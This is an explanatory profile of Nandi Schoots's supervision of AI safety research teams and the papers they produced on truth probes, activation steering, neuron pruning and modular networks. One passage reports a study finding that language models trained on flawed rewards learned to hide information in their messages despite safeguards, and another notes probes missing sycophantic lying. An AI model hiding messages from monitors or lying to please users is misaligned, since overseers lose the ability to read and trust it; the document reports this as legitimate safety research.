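# Nandi Schoots as a supervisor of early-career AI safety researchers

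## The programmes and the record of supervision

Nandi Schoots is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford who works on neural networks. Since 2023 she has supervised early-career researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Two of her teams were part of a London programme in which small groups go from a research question to a finished paper in about three months. She has also mentored at MATS, a larger programme in California, and supervised at least one project whose paper mentions no programme. Most of this work is about what happens inside language models, the systems behind chatbots, as they run.

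She did her doctorate in the Safe and Trusted AI group of King's College London and Imperial College London, under Peter McBurney of King's and Murray Shanahan of Imperial and DeepMind. She describes this in MATS's profile *Nandi Schoots*, along with her post in Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funds that post through a fellowship, and its *Nandi Schoots* page lists her in the class of 2024. Both profiles still list the Oxford post, so she probably holds it in December 2026, but neither profile is dated. Papers from 2023 and early 2024 list her at King's, which suggests that she was still a doctoral student when she took on her first team.

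She had helped to start a training programme well before that. The first AI Safety Camp met in Gran Canaria in April 2018, with Schoots as "interviews & programme leader", according to an account co-written by Linda Linsefors, who had the idea for the camp. Thirty-two people applied, and the organisers accepted 25, four of whom could not come. Participants proposed the topics, formed five teams around the popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. There were no teachers. Teams could write to senior researchers for advice, but many were slow to reply, which the organisers named as one of two main things to improve. They also suggested limiting teams to four people, after a team of five had split in two. The programmes in which Schoots later supervised have teams of about that size and, unlike the camp, attach an experienced researcher to each team.

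### How a Labs project runs

AI Safety Hub Labs ran in the summer of 2023 and was later renamed LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs). The call for applications for the following summer describes the programme as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" (LASR Labs, 2024). The basic arrangement has stayed the same. A more senior researcher supervises each team, programme staff manage the project, and the team works towards a paper in the style of a machine learning workshop or conference.

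A round begins with choosing a problem. Under the 2024 plan, participants would spend the first week criticising about twelve possible projects with help from staff, who would then match them into teams based on their preferences. LASR Labs counts this week as training, arguing that a sense of which projects are promising often takes years to develop. The remaining eleven weeks were for research and writing. Staff offered optional reading groups, pair programming, talks and career coaching. The only mandatory support was "accountability", meaning that someone would check whether the work was progressing.

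The biggest changes are in how much time participants give and what they get in return. The 2023 figures come from AI Safety Hub, and the 2027 figures come from LASR Labs' announcement of the round that runs from January 11 to April 9.

| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 | January to April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Attendance | Part-time or full-time | Full-time, in London | Full-time, in London |
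| Team size | 3 to 5 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Pay and expenses | Unpaid | Travel, weekday lunch and dinner | £15,000, plus food, office space and flights |

AI Safety Hub said it didn't pay participants in 2023 because it was short of funds. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended £37,359 for the programme under its old name. The grant in its *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* was about six times as large, at £230,010. By spring 2025, participants were getting a stipend of £11,000. A part-time team in 2023 would have had far fewer hours for a project than the full-time team Schoots co-supervised a year later, which matters when judging the papers.

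### The two Labs teams

Reading the papers requires some knowledge of how a language model works. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. It is a neural network, a very large calculation that uses numbers called weights, which are set by training on example text and then stay fixed. The calculation is done in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes on a new list. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The number it produces is called an activation, and it varies with the text. The 2023 team's paper, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023), uses φ(x) for the activation vector of one layer, a list of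 *d* numbers that depends on the text *x*. For example, the layer produces one list for "Are cats mammals? Yes." and another for "Are cats mammals? No."

The 2023 team consisted of Ian Fan, Hugo Fry, Seamus Fallows and Jamie Wright, and AI Safety Hub names Schoots as their supervisor. Their paper examines a method for telling from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Wright gave Oxford as an affiliation. The other three signed as independent researchers, which made them close to the kind of participant the programme was meant for. Schoots is listed last of the five authors, the usual place for a supervisor in machine learning. The acknowledgements credit AI Safety Hub Labs with supporting the research. SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, accepted the paper for NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. The team also wrote a blog post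 with further experiments.

Acceptance at a workshop is limited evidence of a supervisor's ability, because teams that completed the LASR Labs programme could generally expect it whoever supervised them. Each of the five teams in the 2023 round had a different supervisor, and four had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, by LASR Labs's count. In a later call for applications, LASR Labs reported that all five teams in 2024 had papers accepted.

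In 2024, Schoots and Dylan Cope jointly supervised Yohan Mathew, Ollie Matthews, Robert McCarthy and Joan Velja on a project at LASR Labs. The team say so in their online summary, where they also thank the programme lead, Erin Robertson, and the research lead, Charlie Griffin, for helping to run the project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided processing time, and Anthropic provided credits for the use of its models. The team found that language models can come to hide information in their messages when training rewards them for the wrong thing, and that standard safeguards did not fully prevent this.

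Three NeurIPS workshops accepted versions of the work in 2024, each under a different title. *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, was a poster at the Safe Generative AI workshop. *Steganography in Large Language Models*, by Mathew, McCarthy and colleagues, was a poster at a workshop on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Steganography means hiding a message inside another, innocent-looking one. SoLaR, which had accepted the 2023 team's paper, listed *Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* by Mathew, McCarthy and colleagues (2024).

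The full 40-page paper, *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025), then appeared in the proceedings of IJCNLP-AACL, a language processing conference held in Mumbai in December 2025. Christian Schroeder de Witt is a seventh author, although the team's summary names only Schoots and Cope as supervisors. The paper was published about fifteen months after the 2024 round ended on September 20. Twelve weeks were enough for a workshop paper, but the conference version needed people who would keep working on it after the programme. Schoots and Cope are both still listed as authors, though the list doesn't show how the later work was divided.

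### Projects outside Labs

The clearest statement of how much Schoots put into a project is in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024), a paper with no stated link to Labs or MATS. It studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The main author was Teun van der Weij of Utrecht University. According to the contributions note, both senior authors supervised the project, Schoots "for longer and more intensively" than Massimo Poesio, even though Poesio was also at Utrecht and Schoots was in London. This is a single line in a paper Schoots co-authored, and it gives no hours or tasks. But author lists rarely provide even that much detail, and neither Labs paper has a comparable public account of what each supervisor did.

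*Dissecting Large Language Models* (2023), which Schoots wrote with Nicholas Pochinkov alone, removes neurons from a model to weaken one skill while sparing others. It also went to SoLaR. It is safest to call this paper joint work rather than supervision, because co-authorship does not establish that one person supervised the other. The same goes for a 2023 paper on steering that Schoots wrote with Ole Jorgensen, Cope and her own doctoral supervisor, Shanahan. These projects did feed into one another. Van der Weij and colleagues adapted an experimental method from *Dissecting Large Language Models*, and they thank both Pochinkov and Jorgensen for ideas, code or feedback. A newcomer who worked with Schoots in this period could therefore build on other people's recent experiments and ask the people who had run them.

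### MATS and later teams

MATS is organised around mentors, who each lead a research stream, rather than around teams as Labs is. The MATS website describes a cohort as 12 weeks in Berkeley, after which selected fellows can stay on for six to twelve months in London. The summer 2024 cohort had a ten-week research phase, with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, or a little over two fellows per mentor.

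Schoots's profile there has no list of the people she mentored, but MATS's *Satvik Golechha* page places Golechha in her interpretability stream that summer, working on modularity in neural networks. Interpretability research tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. A modular network, one that divides into separate parts, should be easier to study because researchers can examine one part at a time.

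Two papers followed. Golechha, Cope and Schoots found that ordinary trained networks hardly divide into separate groups of neurons, so they added a penalty during training that discouraged groups from interacting. On a standard set of small images, the groups then learned separate, smaller circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given task). Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues applied the idea to a wider range of networks, including the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The circuits were again smaller, but the groups did not specialise more by task. This is useful to know, because specialisation is much of what one would want from a modular network.

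Abate, who leads the Oxford group, and Velja, from the 2024 LASR team, co-wrote the wider study, so at least one participant went on working with Schoots on a different subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Joan Velja* page now gives Velja's organisation as the University of Oxford, but doesn't name the group. Golechha has moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and has become a supervisor at LASR Labs. Felix Hofstätter, a participant in another of the 2023 teams, is also listed as a supervisor there.

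Schoots is not on the list, which covers what LASR Labs calls the current and previous cohort and was posted before the 2027 supervisors were announced. Her 2024 team therefore appears to be her most recent one there, and Golechha is the only MATS fellow whom a public page links to her by name. Supervision that has not yet led to a paper or a profile would not show up in these sources, so she may well have supervised more people.

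There is little testimony from participants. After the 2024 round, LASR Labs reported that participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10 on average, and it published three anonymous testimonials. One praises "a supervisor who was very hands-on and made sure that we succeeded", which would fit well with the note in van der Weij's paper. But none of the testimonials names a supervisor, and five teams took part that summer, so the remark could just as easily be about another supervisor.

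## Experiments that read or change activations

The 2023 Labs project was about reading a model's activations, while two other projects from around that time, with Ole Jorgensen and Teun van der Weij, were about changing them. All three relied on the assumption that a property such as truth corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can read the property by measuring how far the activations lie along that direction, or change the model's behaviour by shifting the activations along it.

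### Training a truth probe without labels

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Researchers usually train one on statements that people have labeled true or false. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without those labels, using the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

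The method starts with contrast pairs, such as the "Yes" and "No" versions of "Are cats mammals?", written x⁺ and x⁻. Researchers record the activations for both, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). A lazy probe could simply learn to spot the word "Yes", so they rescale the "Yes" group and the "No" group separately, giving each a mean of zero. The probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights, θ, adds a constant and squeezes the total into a number p(x) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and the constant to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

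(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is 0.01, the second is 0.04 and the loss is 0.05. The first term is also zero for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, but the second term penalizes that probe with a loss of 0.25.

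Such a probe answers a question by comparing the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) with 0.5. Fry and colleagues first showed that this is equivalent to checking whether θ · (φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) is positive. The probe therefore uses only the difference between the two activation vectors, so true and false statements don't need to form two separate clusters. They also advised against treating the outputs as probabilities. One of their models, UnifiedQA, processes the question with an encoder and produces the answer with a decoder. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the probe gave more confident outputs on the encoder, but its accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder.

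The team then proposed a simpler loss that might explain what CCS is picking up. They called it the Midpoint-Displacement loss:

λσₘ² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

Each statement in a pair has a position along the direction θ, whose length the team fixed at 1. σ_d² is the average squared gap between the two positions, and σₘ² is the average square of their sum (twice their midpoint). λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 0.9, a pair at positions 2 and −2 has a gap of 4 and a sum of 0, so it contributes −1.6. A pair at 5 and 1 has the same gap but a sum of 6, so it contributes 30.8. Lower is better, so the best direction puts the members of each pair far apart and keeps the midpoints close together. CCS should favour similar directions, because its squeezing function flattens out at both ends. If both statements lie far out on the same side, their outputs are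 both close to 1 (or both close to 0), however large the gap between them.

The experiments used the language models UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The five datasets covered film and product reviews, yes-or-no questions, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. The team took 1,000 examples from each dataset, 600 for training and 400 for testing. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

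| Probe | Average test accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Direction in which the differences vary most | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% | 0.36 |

CCS's similarity to itself was only 0.78, because training from different random starting points gave different directions. Compared with that ceiling, 0.63 is high. The team chose λ to maximise the similarity, but adjusting a single number leaves little room to fit a direction in a space of about a thousand dimensions, and the best λ was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset. These results therefore support the explanation of CCS fairly well.

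The accuracy gain is less convincing. The team used labels to choose the λ that gave 75.6%, although the main attraction of CCS is that it avoids labels. AI Safety Hub lists this as the project's limitation. Classifying by the direction in which the differences vary most requires neither labels nor λ, and it already beat CCS by two points. Almost all of the net gain comes from four of the twenty combinations of model and dataset. On news topics, CCS scored close to chance for most of the models while the labelled probe scored about 95%, so CCS failed to find information that was in the activations.

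In the companion blog post, the team corrupted models' ability to answer questions and found that CCS lost some accuracy but stayed relatively accurate. A truth probe would be most useful in this situation, where the model's answer is wrong but its activations still carry the right one.

### Later evidence on truth probes

Two years later, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) returned to the question of what CCS does and borrowed the Labs paper's term "displacement". Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama 2 7B from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. On statements about cities, accuracy was about 99% every time. On a set of sentence pairs, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a researcher could get a good or bad probe by luck.

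They also removed each term of the loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the second term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, but the first term alone gave only 60% to 70%. Blocking the all-0.5 solution in other ways didn't restore the accuracy, so the second term must do more than rule that solution out. Schouten and Bloem found that it draws the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, which often include the contrast between "yes" and "no". The Labs results had suggested this, because when Fry's team chose λ for accuracy, it was often near 0, where the midpoints hardly matter and only the spread of the differences counts.

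Schouten and Bloem argue that researchers should look for a direction in which the sum of each pair is small relative to the overall variation. They turned this into an eigenproblem, a standard kind of matrix calculation with an exact solution. Their method performed about as well as CCS and gave the same answer every time. It improves on the 2023 loss because a relative measure has no λ to choose.

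*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced another method that works without labels and outperformed CCS. The new method scored 77% against 67% for CCS on school mathematics problems, and 91% against 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The comparison gave CCS an advantage by using its best layer and the better of the two possible ways to assign "true" and "false".

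Probes trained with labels have problems too, mostly when researchers use them on a kind of statement they weren't trained on. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated versions of the same facts. The problem went away in the middle layers, but a researcher who tested only on simple facts would have missed it.

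In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of statements on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or facts within a novel, transferred well to the other four. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), where the model answered a science question and then switched to a supposed expert's answer when asked again. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A general truth direction therefore seems to exist, but training on one kind of statement may not find it, so a probe meant to catch a model lying has to be trained on the kind of lie that matters.

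The study by Ying and colleagues also bears on how the Labs team measured similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a version that gives less weight to directions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%. Fry's team themselves suggested checking how often two probes agree on the same questions. Without that check, it is hard to know how alike probes with a similarity of 0.63 are.

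### Steering and mean-centring

In activation steering, researchers compute a steering vector from example texts, multiply it by a number called the injection coefficient, and add the result to the model's activations. The coefficient sets how strongly the vector steers the model. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

The simplest way to make a vector for, say, fantasy stories is to run the model on many of them and average the activations. Jorgensen (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, found a problem with this. In every layer of every GPT-2 model in the study, activations are not centred on zero. An average over fantasy stories therefore contains a large component that any other text would produce as well, and adding it pushes the model partly in a direction unrelated to fantasy. Mean-centring removes this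 component by subtracting the average activations over a broad collection of text:

steering vector = average over the target texts − average over general text

A common alternative to mean-centring subtracts the activations for an opposite, such as those for hateful text from those for loving text. That works when there is an obvious opposite, but mean-centring can also be used when there isn't one, as with a genre.

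The method first appeared in Jorgensen's master's thesis at Imperial College London. Its title page names Murray Shanahan, Schoots and Dylan Cope as supervisors, a role that the later paper's author list could not show. Jorgensen thanks all three for being "incredibly generous with their time" and for their support whenever the research changed direction. Thesis acknowledgements are usually kind, but this is one of the few accounts by a named person of working with Schoots.

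The four then wrote a paper together in December 2023. They steered models away from toxic text and steered unfinished stories towards a chosen genre. They also improved function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, and reported beating earlier methods by a significant margin. In *Overview of me*, Jorgensen lists a best paper award for this work from a workshop at AAAI 2024, a large AI conference.

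### Weakening a broad skill

Most steering experiments at the time dealt with one fairly narrow trait. Van der Weij and colleagues asked whether steering could weaken a skill as broad as coding. They expected it to work less well, because coding may consist of many narrower skills with no direction in common. They also expected a larger alignment tax, which is the general performance a model loses from applying a safety method.

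The researchers ran Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023, on 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, code in general and Python. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), which can draw on everything before it, and averaged them. They then subtracted the code vector and added the text vector, because Jorgensen had found that using a second average helps.

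Any large enough disturbance will make a model worse at coding, so the team compared the real vectors with copies whose numbers had been shuffled. A shuffled vector changes the activations by the same total amount but has no meaningful direction. If shuffled vectors had damaged coding as selectively as the real ones, the direction would have been irrelevant. They performed about as well as real vectors at the worse layers, but clearly less well than real vectors at the better layers.

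The team measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct, compared with the same model without steering. At layer 15, when steering reduced accuracy on code by 10%, accuracy on text fell by about 3%. When it reduced accuracy on code by 40%, accuracy on text fell by 20%. Steering became less selective as it got stronger, and a developer would probably accept only the mild version. Pruning, which removes neurons, was considerably more selective.

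Python was no easier to target than code in general, contrary to the team's expectation. They suggest that Python may have made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, in which case the two vectors would capture nearly the same thing. Meta has not published that data, so the team couldn't check. Trying a rarer programming language would have helped test this explanation.

Steering against code at layer 0 unexpectedly made the model better at code relative to text. The team offer a speculative explanation based on copy suppression, in which later parts of a model suppress a word that earlier parts have predicted. Steering at layer 0 might leave those later parts nothing to suppress. The team didn't test this explanation, but the result still shows that a steering vector may not have its intended effect at every layer.

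### Steering several behaviours at once

A developer would rarely want to change only one behaviour, so the team's second set of experiments used questions about five: myopia (preferring a quick reward), wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Each question had two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. For example, one myopia question offered a choice between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 in a month.

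For each behaviour, they ran the model on 500 questions, once with the matching answer attached and once with the other, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. They then counted how often the steered model chose the matching answer on new questions. They excluded settings where more than 5% of the answers were invalid, or where the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time, because always answering "A", for example, doesn't show a preference for the behaviour.

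Using one vector at a time worked for every behaviour except sycophancy. The team then merged all five vectors into one, using weighted and unweighted sums or averages, and added or subtracted the result. This was largely unsuccessful, and only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally made matching answers rarer and subtracting it made them more common, the opposite of the intended effect.

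Injecting the five vectors at separate layers, from 11 to 15, worked better than merging them. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unstably. Sycophancy again didn't respond, but it hadn't responded to its own vector alone either, so this is little evidence about combining vectors. At moderate strength, the model's next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. The team had worried that injecting a vector at layer 11 would interfere with the one at layer 12, but this seemed to do less harm than merging. They used one coefficient for all five vectors, so better tuning might have improved the weaker results.

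Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, cite the failure of merged vectors as their reason for using separate layers. They steered Phi-3 towards a format and a length at the same time, and in another test towards lowercase text without a certain word. Both properties improved in both tests. They expected conflicting instructions to cause more trouble but didn't test them.

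Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, investigated why adding vectors sometimes fails. In four models of up to 70 billion parameters, they steered three properties: the language of the answer, its length and whether the model refuses harmful requests. They tuned the layer and strength separately for each vector. Language and refusal combined well on all four models, and their vectors were almost perpendicular. Language and brevity overlapped slightly in the later layers and combined less reliably, usually doing worse than a written instruction. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. With only three properties tested, this is still a conjecture, and it may not explain the 2024 failures, because van der Weij's team didn't report the angles between their five vectors. But researchers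 can easily check the angle between two vectors before they try combining them.

A month later, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the vectors but replaced the fixed coefficient with a small trained gate for each one, which sets its strength according to the current activations. They tested 126 pairings of a language with a behaviour on nine models. Fixed strengths scored 49.6%, gates trained separately 64.8%, written instructions 72.4% and gates trained together 82.5%. Gates trained separately did worse than gates trained together because each one received activations that the other vector had already changed. Van der Weij's team had worried about this interaction, which looks more serious here than in their results. But Gurgurov and colleagues steered at every layer, which gives the vectors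 many more chances to interfere than steering with each vector at a single layer, so the low score for fixed strengths doesn't contradict Kang's results.

Later results give less support to the 2024 finding that steering has a small alignment tax. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many kinds of behaviour and found that steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and often strayed from the question. Steering matched prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. In 2024, Van der Weij's team had measured next-token accuracy and multiple-choice answers, which would not reveal rambling replies.

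Some of the damage comes from steering when it isn't needed. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at each layer to estimate whether a token looks like the unwanted behaviour, and scaled the steering strength to that estimate. This reduced toxic text and harmed general performance less than uniform steering did. The gates of Gurgurov and colleagues helped in a similar way. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering and 41.6% with two fixed-strength vectors. Gates trained together did best of these methods, at 63.9%, which is still about seven points lower than without steering.

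## Experiments that remove neurons

Pruning deletes neurons, so it changes a model permanently, unlike steering. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), a longer version of their 2023 workshop paper, Pochinkov and Schoots used pruning to make language models worse at coding while keeping them good at ordinary text. This is a kind of machine unlearning, which means removing something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch.

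### How selective pruning works

The method needs two datasets. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted skill, in this case code. The retain set contains examples of what the model should still do well, here general text from a large public collection with most of the code removed.

Most neurons have activations close to zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a neuron's default, and assume that a neuron matters to a dataset if its activations there are often far from zero. They tried four ways of measuring this and mostly used the mean absolute activation, which was the most reliable:

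importance(D, n) = average of |z(d)| over all d in D

Here z(d) is the activation of neuron n on item d of dataset D. The score compares a neuron's importance to the two datasets:

score(n) = importance(forget set, n) / (importance(retain set, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a neuron does not activate on the retain set. Suppose one neuron averages 0.9 on code and 0.1 on text, and another averages 0.5 on both. Ignoring ε, the first scores 9 and the second 1, so the first is deleted. The second may be just as useful for coding, but deleting it would probably harm performance on ordinary text as much as on code.

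After scoring every neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% by setting the weights into and out of them to zero. Then they measured the activations of the pruned model and deleted another 2%, for 50 rounds in all. They measured again each round because when one part of a network is removed, another part sometimes takes over its function. Each measurement used about 100,000 next-token predictions, and a single consumer graphics card was enough for all the experiments.

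The score is only a rule of thumb. A neuron averaging 0.09 on code and 0.01 on text would also score about 9, although it probably contributes much less to the output. The score also doesn't account for how strongly later layers respond to the neuron.

### What pruning removed

In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, removing enough neurons to cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. Removing fewer neurons was more selective, reducing accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on text. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from text, as one would expect of more similar skills. In image models, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

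Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 Large. They deleted 6.5% of its attention neurons, which are in the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Toxic outputs fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method based on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) had reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity.

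Another experiment compared selective pruning with five other unlearning methods at making a model forget either rockets or mushrooms, two of the 100 classes of small images in CIFAR-100. Selective pruning kept accuracy on the remaining classes at 89.4% and 89.5%, while the other methods kept between 83.7% and 88.9%. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted class, which is ideal but takes a lot of computation, gave about 90%. After pruning, the model recognised no rockets but still recognised 3% of the mushrooms, while three of the other methods got both down to zero. These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, though two classes are a small test.

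Van der Weij and colleagues adapted the coding test for their steering experiments and judged pruning "substantially more effective". For the same 20% loss on text, pruning had reduced OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code about twice as much as steering reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's. But these are different models, and Llama 2 was difficult to prune. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the base version of Llama 2 7B to reduce toxicity, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons (which process each token separately) and 0.5% of the attention neurons did almost no harm. After they deleted the same amount again, the model produced only garbled text. They suspected that they had removed a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers. Pruning might therefore have lost its advantage if both teams had used the same model.

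It is also unclear how much of an improvement in safety these percentages represent. Van der Weij and colleagues doubted that a 20% drop in next-token accuracy on code would make a model with dangerous coding abilities less dangerous. Pochinkov and Schoots noted that pruning may remove a model's knowledge of programming, or only its ability to handle text laid out like code.

### A failure on newer models

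In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tested selective pruning on Gemma 2B and three Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It removed school mathematics while preserving Python coding. It failed to remove coding while preserving mathematics, as the models produced nonsense after losing only one neuron in ten thousand.

Li and colleagues think the two skills probably share neurons. They found two neurons in Gemma that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. However, a neuron that matters equally to both skills scores about 1, and pruning so few neurons should remove only the highest-scoring ones, which are the least shared. The critical neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots encountered seem a better explanation, because deleting a few of them could ruin a model whatever the skill. Checking which neurons the method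 deleted in the failed runs would help settle this.

Li's team proposed two alternatives. The more successful one leaves the neurons in place and checks whether the activations fall within the range typical of the unwanted skill. If they do, it replaces the answer with an error message. For most skills, it reduced performance by more than 80% while reducing other abilities by less than 10%. But the skill is still in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could take out the check.

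Shared neurons are still a difficulty for pruning, and later researchers have tried to limit the damage. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) builds on selective pruning, then adjusts the remaining weights to recover performance on the retained data. *Forget-It-All* (2026) applies pruning to image generators. Deleting every neuron linked to the unwanted concepts spoiled the images, but keeping a small fraction of general-purpose neurons improved them markedly, and the generator still forgot the concepts.

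### Does dropout make neurons more specialised?

Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots expected it to spread each skill over more neurons and make skills harder to separate. Instead, Pythia, the only language model in the study trained without dropout, was the hardest to prune selectively. They then suggested that dropout makes neurons more specialised.

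Their main evidence is a comparison of feed-forward and attention neurons. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on text. A larger gap means more selective pruning.

| Model | Dropout | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
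| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pochinkov and Schoots write that feed-forward pruning was marginally better in Pythia, but in these figures it was marginally worse. It was slightly ahead, by 38.7 to 37.4, on a looser measure of accuracy in their appendix. Either way, the two kinds of neuron were about equally good targets in Pythia, while feed-forward neurons were clearly better in the other three models.

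The pattern only partly fits the dropout explanation. Pythia's feed-forward figure is 13.4 points lower than OPT's, as the explanation predicts. But its attention figure is 18.2 points higher, which accounts for more of the contrast, and a lack of dropout in the feed-forward layers doesn't explain why attention neurons should separate better. The models also differ in that OPT uses a different activation function from the rest, Galactica was trained mainly on scientific text, and RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one. Pythia is the only model without dropout, so anything else that sets it apart could be responsible. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

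Research on modular networks gives the hypothesis some support. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that small image networks trained with dropout, pruning or both tended to divide relatively well into groups of neurons. Lange and colleagues, in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022), found that dropout "dramatically increased modularity". However, a network can divide neatly without each group performing a separate task.

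### Whether a removed skill comes back

Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether further training restores the skill, because they considered retraining large models too expensive. They hypothesised that methods like theirs are more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. The difference matters a great deal for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further.

Research from 2026 suggests that a lot of unlearning is shallow. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which a little fine-tuning on the forgotten material quickly brought it back. In the paper's own experiments, harmless examples about other people or things also restored forgotten facts, as long as they had the same format as the forgotten examples. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), training on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers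 to about 40%.

Forgetting is sometimes harder to undo. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduced an unlearning method that resisted relearning better than three common ones, though not as well as retraining from scratch. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), models never fully regained what they had lost, and the shortfall grew with the amount removed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that networks trained on artificial grammars needed more steps to relearn a rule after a longer period of fine-tuning without it.

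These studies mostly suppressed knowledge through further training rather than by deleting neurons, so they don't establish whether the effects of selective pruning last. Deletion could have a longer-lasting effect, because the weights that carried the skill are gone. But Pochinkov and Schoots measured activations again after every step because other parts of a network can take over, and retraining would give those parts more opportunity to do so. Without a test, it would be unwise to assume that a pruned model has lost a skill permanently.

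### Training networks to be modular

If each skill had its own module, people could remove a skill by deleting its module. Pochinkov and Schoots suggested that their results could help people build such networks, and Schoots pursued the idea with Satvik Golechha. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) state that Golechha did the work as a MATS scholar, and they thank Daniel Filan, whose earlier clustering method they modified. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks accepted the paper as a poster.

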